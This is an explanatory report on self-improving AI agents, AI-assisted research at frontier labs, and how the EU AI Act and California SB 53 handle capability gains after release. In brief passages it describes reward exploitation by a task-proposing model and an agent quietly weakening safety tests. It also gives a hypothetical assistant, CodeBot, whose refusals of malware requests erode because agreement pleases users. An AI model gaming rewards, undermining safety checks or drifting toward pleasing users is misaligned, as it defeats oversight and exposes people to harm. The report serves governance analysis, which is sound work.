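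In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the agent programs better after changing its own code.

Their system starts from one simple agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one.

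After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models' weights never changed, but the agent changed how it worked, for instance by giving itself better editing tools and by making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

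Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so that improved agents couldn't work on their successors. This version improved at first, but its progress quickly slowed. This is good evidence that better agents made better changes, at least for a while.

The new scaffold also worked with models that had not been used to create it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the first scaffold and 59.5% with the final one. Testing the model with only the first scaffold would have understated its success rate by about two-thirds.

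Transfer between benchmarks was less even. The agent developed on SWE-bench reached 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the agent developed on Polyglot itself. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent, so some of what an agent learns this way is specific to the test it trained on.

Other teams have had similar results. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent called SICA went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems after 15 rounds of editing its own code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, or different agents' attempts at the same task, whereas earlier systems looked at one failure at a time. These comparisons help to separate a real weakness from bad luck. The system raised a fairly small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8%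 to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. With the same scaffold, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 96.9%.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores on SWE-bench samples of 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 56.7% for one successor and 78.3% for the Mendel version. It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from better methods, because the agents used different underlying models and newer models start from higher scores.

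All of these systems work on programming, where getting better at the task also makes an agent better at changing itself. Learning to write poetry would not help an agent in this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limitation in *Hyperagents* by letting the agent edit both how it does its tasks and the procedure that produces its improvements.

Their agent learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, reaching a median score of 0.71 over five runs, while a comparable system built by people scored 0.63. The agent's initial score was zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. Agents that had practiced on paper review and robotics were then much better at producing graders for mathematical proofs, a task on which the original agent had made no progress in 50 attempts. They had learned general ways to improve, such as keeping a record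 of past results.

The researchers kept the model frozen and the tests fixed, and they write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The Darwin Gödel Machine has similar limits. One run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model's abilities constrain what better scaffolding can achieve.

Most of these changes happen in a research project, before anyone uses the agent for real work. Live-SWE-agent is an exception because it rewrites its tools while solving a problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

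AI research agents have also rewritten their own scaffolds. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let a research agent work on its own code for eight days without human help. It kept a change only if the new version did better on tests the agent couldn't see, which makes it harder to raise the score without improving the agent. It found seven successive improvements, including a new search method and better ways to manage its memory. The strongest version matched or beat a research agent that human engineers had built for production use, and the gains carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task.

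### Weights

An agent can also provide the material for retraining its own model. Researchers usually call this *continual learning* when the model keeps learning without losing what it knew. Retraining is more expensive than adding a skill file, and people can't read the resulting weights. Yan and colleagues give these reasons for leaving the weights unchanged in OpenSkill.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more advanced attempts. One model, the proposer, invents tasks, and another, the solver, tries to do them. Both learn from the results by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes successful behavior more likely. A library of skills guides the proposer and grows during training.

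The proposer earns the most for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. If the solver succeeds in a fraction $v$ of its attempts at a valid task, the proposer's reward is

$$R = 1 - 2\left|v - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The proposer's reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. Voyager's prompt described much the same goal in words. But a proposer could exploit this reward by inventing a task with a wrong answer, which would make the task look difficult. Invalid tasks therefore earn no reward, and a task is valid only if the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's.

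This method improved open models by up to 42.9 points on tests of software tool use and up to 12.0 points on logic puzzles. Huang and colleagues saw especially large improvements in models that were poorly suited to the tests at first. The validity check limits how far the solver can advance, because it discards a good task if the solver usually gives the same wrong answer to it.

Huang and colleagues see a general trade-off. In a narrow setting such as a game or a programming test, feedback is reliable but the model learns only a narrow range of things. A model that can invent any task gets more variety but also more tasks with bad answers, and training on those can make it worse. Stored skills are hard to check for the same reason, but a mistake in the weights is much harder to find and remove.

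Other researchers are combining approaches. *HELIX* (2026), for example, proposes a cycle that improves a model and its scaffold together. Skill Self-Play changes a model's weights during a training run that its developers set up and control, not while customers are using the model.

### The next model

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. By November it was more than 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in 2026 and engineers approved it, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming.

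The share of code is a poor measure of how fast research is going, because writing code is only part of the job and more code can mean more to check. *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 software developers at many companies. AI made individual developers more productive, but review time and the number of bugs grew several times faster than productivity did. These developers worked on ordinary software teams, not in AI laboratories, but the same problems could mean that eight times as much code per engineer, another of Anthropic's figures, does not bring eight times as much progress.

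A better measure is how much research AI systems can do without close supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI at least collaborates with people on over 90% of the work. Most of the work therefore still involved people closely in August, but the change over five months was very large.

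*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. The ratio measures how much work the company gives its agents, but not how useful the results are. Anthropic has announced that it may soon reach a threshold in its safety policy, defined as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

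This is not yet full recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and might never do so, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. People still direct most of the work, and the models can't do some of it. GPT-6, for instance, failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

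### What this means for the speed of progress

Helping to build the next model affects the speed of progress more than the other kinds of self-improvement do. A skill library helps one agent, or a few that share it, mostly with tasks that their model could nearly do already. A better scaffold gets more out of a model, but the model still limits what the agent can do. A better model raises that limit for every agent that uses it. If it also speeds up work on the next model, major advances can come closer together, leaving governments less time to respond to each one.

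Progress need not keep accelerating. Each advance may need more work than the last, because researchers tend to make the easier improvements first. The time an advance takes is the amount of work divided by the speed of working. If the next model needs twice as much work but AI lets the laboratory work three times as fast, the model arrives in two-thirds of the time. If the work then triples while the speed only doubles, progress slows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that progress could follow an S-shaped curve, speeding up for a time and then leveling off.

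Voyager shows very little about whether AI progress is speeding up, since its programs for mining and smelting were of no use in building GPT-4's successor. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are much better evidence that it is, even though the companies chose what to measure.

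## How far does law lag behind AI, and when does the lag matter?

The abilities of the best AI models change within months, while businesses take years to adopt the models and major laws take years to write and apply. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A faulty hiring system does damage only once employers use it, so lawmakers have until then to regulate it. But a hospital can suffer a cyberattack as soon as one attacker has a good enough model.

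### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2025, the highest score on the index among ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared in September 2024, and the record has since risen by about 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of four measures of ability found a change of speed in the index and in some of the others.

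In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line Epoch had fitted to earlier models gives about 168 for that week, and 174 is at the very top of its 90% prediction range. Later that month Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, so the result is less likely to be a fluke and progress may have sped up again.

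The scores are imprecise. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, was 159 to 166, a spread equal to half a year of progress.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures ability in human working time. It set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then give the same tasks to an agent. They fit a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

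$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

The *time horizon* $h$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so it would still fail about half the time on tasks of that length. If $\beta$ were 1, o3 would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 28 minutes.

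METR is running short of long tasks for testing AI agents. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR warns on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The method therefore reveals little about an agent that does several days' work.

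The horizon also varies widely with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for programming and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. An agent that could manage two hours of programming would manage between one and three minutes of such computer use. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within programming, time may be a poor guide to difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on paid software jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours involved, was unrelated to whether the model succeeded.

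A regulator cannot tell from either measure how much harm a model could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. These models made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Public scores also leave out the more capable systems that leading companies keep for internal use.

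Both measures also miss whatever an agent has learned since its last test, such as new programs in a skill library like Voyager's.

### How fast businesses adopt it

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys cited by Fortune in December 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, but the overall share is rising gradually.

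Individuals have been quicker to adopt AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

The number of users is a poor measure of how much they rely on AI. A company that has reorganized around AI agents and one that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot may each count as one business using AI. Most of the economic effect, good or bad, probably comes from the first kind of company, so the Census figure may overstate how much businesses rely on AI.

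Adoption statistics can also hide change. Liu points out that once companies have installed a general-purpose robot platform, improvements could spread by software update faster than the responsible institutions can adjust. This applies even more to ordinary AI services, which need no new machinery. A firm that started using a chatbot in 2024 may now be using a far more capable model through the same interface, but the statistics would not count it as a new user.

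### The EU AI Act, from proposal to delay

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets heavier duties for "high-risk" ones, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still working on the text. They added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

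Most of its duties came later, in stages. The table combines the dates in the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), with the highest score any model had reached on Epoch's index by each date. Epoch's data begin in 2023.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | – |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 130 |
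| February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 | 143 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 | 148 |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes a delay for high-risk uses | 55 | 153 |
| July 2026 | Amendment with the delay enters into force | 63 | 162 |
| December 2026 | New bans apply | 67 | 174 |
| December 2027 | Duties for most stand-alone high-risk uses apply | 79 | – |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 87 | – |

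Drafting took only about half of the 79 months between the proposal and the new date for stand-alone systems. Progress during drafting was also fairly slow, at least on this index. The record rose by 4 points between GPT-4's release and the Act's entry into force, then by 32 over the next two years of preparation.

Those two years were meant to end on 2 August 2026, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started. These include systems that analyze job applicants' CVs, grade exams or assess loans (Euronews, 2025). The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It gave stand-alone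 systems another 16 months and AI in regulated products another 12.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the official reasons in its preamble. Technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The standards matter because they turn broad legal requirements into steps an engineer can follow. A company that complies with an official standard is also legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty.

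The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the AI Act's technical standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished. It took 41 months from the request, slightly longer than the drafting of the entire Act.

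So the postponement was deliberate, but it followed a failure to get ready on time. Lawmakers also had other motives. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement, presents the amendment as a step toward a more competitive Europe. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only bought time. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so a later start date does not fix its main fault.

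The Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, so that it wouldn't have to guess when everyone would be ready. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the standards may not exist by then.

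Some lag will remain even after 2027. If a company lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. The Act's history supports this, though it suggests that passing laws faster would have solved only part of the problem.

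The 2026 amendment to the Act took eight months from proposal to entry into force, although the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warned that the Act "will be difficult to amend". The amendment postponed some duties, which is easier than agreeing on new ones, but it also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The EU can evidently legislate within a year when there is a deadline and broad agreement.

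The delay is also weak evidence that law can't keep up with frontier AI, because it mostly concerns ordinary uses of AI in offices, schools and products, and it left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

### The case for letting law lag

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new ability changes little until people use it. Somebody has to turn it into a product, and then organizations have to change how they work, which can take decades. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If they are right, law should be compared with the pace of adoption rather than the pace of new models, and governments would have the years between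 invention and widespread use to see problems and respond. The Census figures fit this picture well.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) add in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that much of the necessary law already exists. A company that keeps publishing false and damaging statements about someone can be liable for defamation whether a person or a language model wrote them. If an autonomous machine injures somebody, courts can consider, as they usually do, whether the design was defective, warnings were missing or the operator was careless. Fraud law also covers fraud carried out by a chatbot.

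General law has an advantage for AI that changes after release. Negligence depends on whether people took reasonable care, so it can cover an agent's behavior whether it came from the original model or from a skill the agent wrote later. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody drafting a statute could have predicted.

Dickinson and Frazier worry most that bad rules last, because companies build their procedures around a law and some come to depend on it. Dickinson and Frazier compare writing detailed AI statutes now to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard before people understood how the chemicals that manufacturers used to meet it harmed health. AI laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power may similarly end up covering many more models than legislators intended.

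If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier favor the expiry dates and compulsory reviews that Marchant also recommends, along with "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the government can enforce it. The Commission's rejected plan for the AI Act was close to a sunrise clause. The Act partly supports their argument, since it set a date for duties that neither companies nor regulators were ready for. But lawmakers changed the Act within two years, so it has been less rigid than Dickinson and Frazier feared.

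The case for waiting is fairly strong for the uses that the EU postponed. A biased hiring tool does more harm as more employers adopt it, anti-discrimination law already covers employers, and a government can correct a bad practice once it finds it. But bad practices can be hard to find, because a rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision and won't sue over a claim they don't know they have.

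### Harm that needs only a few users

An AI-assisted cyberattack doesn't require AI to be widely adopted. An attacker needs no budget approval, staff training or new building, and a hospital can be a victim without using AI itself. Citing security analyses by AI companies, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. These attackers are a tiny share of AI users, so adoption surveys would give little warning of what they can do.

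Narayanan and Kapoor respond that defenders get better tools too. A software company can use AI to find the flaws in its own product before an attacker does, and this may well decide who gains more in the long run. But after finding a flaw, the company has to write a fix, and then every customer has to install it, including hospitals and small firms with old systems and few technical staff. This is the kind of slow organizational change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and here it helps the attacker.

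Existing law also helps less against AI-assisted hacking than it does with hiring or defective machines. Hacking is already a crime, but the attacker may be anonymous or in another country. To win a case against the company that made the model, the victim would have to show that the model contributed to the attack and that the company had been careless. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether liability law can handle such cases. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk, and several businesses may share responsibility for one system.

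Dickinson and Frazier reply that courts have handled complicated technology before and can ease the burden of proof when evidence is unusually hard to get. They admit that courts are sometimes slow but think slowness is often better than locking in a mistake. That is reasonable for a defamation case, where a late judgment can still compensate the victim, but it is less reassuring if attackers have moved on to better models by the time a court works out who was responsible for the first attack.

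Dickinson and Frazier's warning about bad rules still applies. A hasty law against models that can find security flaws could keep those models from the people who fix the flaws. But they also allow for narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates a new risk to society as a whole. The dispute over cyberattacks is therefore partly about whether such a risk has already arrived.

Biological weapons are a more extreme case, because a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. Companies have sometimes acted before any law required it. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Such measures can come much faster than legislation, but they are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

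### AI inside the laboratory

The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. They can use a new model as soon as it works, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator. Anthropic already uses Claude for most of its new code, while three-quarters of US businesses don't use AI.

Some harms could begin inside an AI company before it releases a model. An agent working on the next model might introduce a security flaw or weaken a safety test without the staff noticing, or somebody could steal an unreleased model. These harms could happen even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly argue, a much better model would still need years to transform hospitals or law firms.

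Faster research inside the companies would also make every other delay matter more. Before reasoning models, the best score on Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 20 points in the 39 months it took to draft the AI Act, compared with about 46 at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If AI raises the rate further, a legislature working at the same speed would fall further behind.

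General law offers little protection while an AI system remains inside the company developing it, because there may be no outside victim to bring a claim and the company holds nearly all the evidence. Rules that apply when a system is sold or used don't help much either. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, covers companies that put systems for making these images on the market or into service, and people who use them for that purpose, but it deliberately leaves developers free to build the underlying ability.

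Outsiders know least about this stage of development, so they are most likely to write bad rules for it. A reporting requirement would be easier to correct than detailed rules on how to do research. But Dickinson and Frazier warn that reporting requirements achieve nothing if the government has no experts to read the reports. They cite the environmental impact statements that US law requires for some government decisions. Each statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and there is little information on whether the benefits justify the expense.

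Outside experts can already do some of this work. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. Such assessments can inform governments about a laboratory months before a product reaches the market, but unless a law requires access, outsiders depend on the company to let them in.

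## What do today's AI rules miss when an agent learns after release?

The main laws on frontier AI decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, and they rely heavily on tests run before release. When an agent writes itself new skills, neither the training figure nor the earlier test results change. Developers have some continuing duties, but the laws can still easily miss an improvement that comes from a user's agent or another company's scaffold.

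### Train, freeze, test, release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. Because the weights are frozen, the test results hold until the next version. If a government institute checks whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it tests the same weights that the public will use.

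*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough formula for many large language models:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 9.5 trillion tokens would take about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

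*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute thresholds appealed to regulators. As long as progress came mainly from training larger models on more text, compute was a fair guide to what a model could do. Regulators could monitor compute by tracking chips and energy, and a threshold affected only a few rich companies. A company can also estimate how much compute it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

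### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

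California's law, SB 53, sets a compute threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. This includes compute for the original training and for any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Before or when releasing a new or "substantially modified" model, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

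The European compute threshold is already becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. EU governments and experts had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A compute threshold can therefore cover models no longer near the frontier. It can also miss a smaller model that somebody has greatly improved by other means.

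### Who is responsible for a change?

The European Commission's guidelines count anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. The provider of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing its risks throughout that lifecycle, so one test before release is not enough.

The guidelines are more lenient for other companies. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP model above, a third is about $1.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

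The European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risks. It acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. The guidelines are not binding, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new guidance on general-purpose models among the developments of summer 2026. The one-third figure is therefore best read as the Commission's position in July 2025.

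The table compares three changes to a model that both laws already cover.

| Change after release | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Still the same model, and the developer's duties continue | The extra compute counts, and releasing a substantially modified version requires a new report |
| Another company fine-tunes it with 1% of the original compute | That company does not normally become a provider | That company is not a "frontier developer" unless it uses, or plans to use, enough compute itself |
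| A user's agent adds programs to a skill library | No training compute and no new provider | No training compute and no new report |

The last row describes an agent like Voyager. In the EU, the original provider must still assess its model's risks, which could include what agents are learning to do with it. In California, the developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The state's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A developer therefore couldn't avoid reporting a deadly cyberattack simply because the agent had learned the technique after release, but the report would come only after the attack.

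Caputo sees a problem with the AI Act's rules for frontier AI, which apply to "models" even though systems and agents may be becoming the more important source of risk. The Commission's broad reading of "model" helps when the provider makes the change, but not much when the agent's new ability is stored in files on a customer's computer.

### How much is an improvement worth in training compute?

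Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare a better scaffold with a bigger training run. They start with a model trained on an amount of compute $C$ and measure how well it does on a benchmark with some enhancement, such as a web browser. They then estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to do equally well without the enhancement. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

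$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose the $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP model gets a new scaffold with a gain of 5 on some task. It now performs that task like a model trained on $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, twice the EU threshold, but its counted compute is still $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, below the threshold. The same is true if the gain comes from a skill library, because writing and storing skills doesn't train the model.

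Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and did no experiments of their own. Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Four examples show how the costs vary:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
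| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

When an enhancement did require fine-tuning, it typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The Commission's one-third guideline is more than 30 times higher, so nearly all of these enhancements would fall below it. The guideline may be a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but the size of a modification is a very poor measure of how much the model has improved.

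A gain of 5 on one benchmark usually improves a model less overall than five times the training compute would, because more training tends to help with everything and an enhancement may help with only one thing. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, though they consider the overall pattern informative.

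Their examples also come from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so adding these abilities afterward would improve the models much less. The finding that enhancements cost little will probably hold up longer. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a programming test without retraining the model.

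Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" to allow for later improvements. A developer would turn on safeguards while a model was still somewhat below the level considered dangerous. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be, since nobody knows which enhancements people will find.

### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call an improvement a *non-model gain* if it doesn't come from a better base model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which makes frontier models, and the rest work at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that testing a model before release will reveal less and less as these gains become more important, because a developer can't try everything that other people will do with the model. They describe three kinds of non-model gain.

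*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model answers, such as by letting it reason longer or make many attempts. With one such technique, a small open model with about 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This concerns Goemans and colleagues because anyone can download an open model, and its safeguards are harder to maintain. If a few more hours of computing can bring an open model level with the best commercial models, restrictions on those commercial models protect less than they appear to.

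*Systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools, prompts and self-improvement schemes, so Voyager's skill library is one source of it. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold for attacks around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on frontier models add nothing dangerous, which makes it hard to pick out the few that do. A good scaffold design can also spread freely once people know how it works.

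*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. The developer can hardly test for this gain, and its size is hard to estimate. But only a few organizations have such assets, so this seems a smaller problem for ordinary AI rules than the other two.

Goemans and colleagues treat *continual learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing during use, as a possible future problem. A model might become less safe if malicious users feed it bad examples, or if it loses some of its safety training while learning something else.

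The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which learns from its users' reactions. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals and explain, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns that agreeing tends to please people, and it refuses less. The original test result is now wrong, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

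In January 2026 the initiative considered continual learning at scale still some way off for frontier models. But agents can already store skills as programs, which are easier to correct than weights because an operator can delete a harmful one. Someone has to find the harmful program first, and neither law requires the user of an agent to look for it.

### Does the base model still set the limit?

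The main objection to this is that a weak model limits what a scaffold can do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If the model sets the limit, regulators can reasonably concentrate on it.

Voyager gives the objection some support, since it found several times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did. But the scaffold also mattered a lot. Even with GPT-4, Voyager did much worse without its critic.

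A limit is useful to a regulator only if testers know roughly where it is. They could find it by testing the model with the best possible scaffold, but Goemans and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that scaffold before release. They expect simple additions to matter less as models improve, while complex systems with many tools and steps may matter more because a strong model can make better use of them.

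They reply that even if the best models set the upper limit, cheap enhancements raise what everyone else can do, so more people become capable of doing harm. They want to add to the existing rules for models rather than replace them.

This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, where an attacker needs only enough ability to break into a poorly defended hospital. It is less convincing against laws meant to cover only the most advanced AI. For those laws, the base model is still the best starting point, if testers allow a generous margin for what people will build around it.

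### Testing where a system is heading

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose that evaluators study a learning system's *trajectory*, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change with experience. An ordinary evaluation measures the system at only one point in time.

They describe everything a system has retained by turn $t$ of session $s$ as its state, $z_{s,t}$. This includes its memories, stored files and weights. Its answer to an input $x$ is drawn from the probability distribution

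$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

A test of a completely frozen system is still informative about the same question a month later, but if the system learns, the answer may change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use "continual learning" more broadly than the Oxford Martin initiative does. They include learning within one conversation and learning stored outside the model, such as agent skills. Voyager is a continual learner by their definition, although GPT-4's weights never changed.

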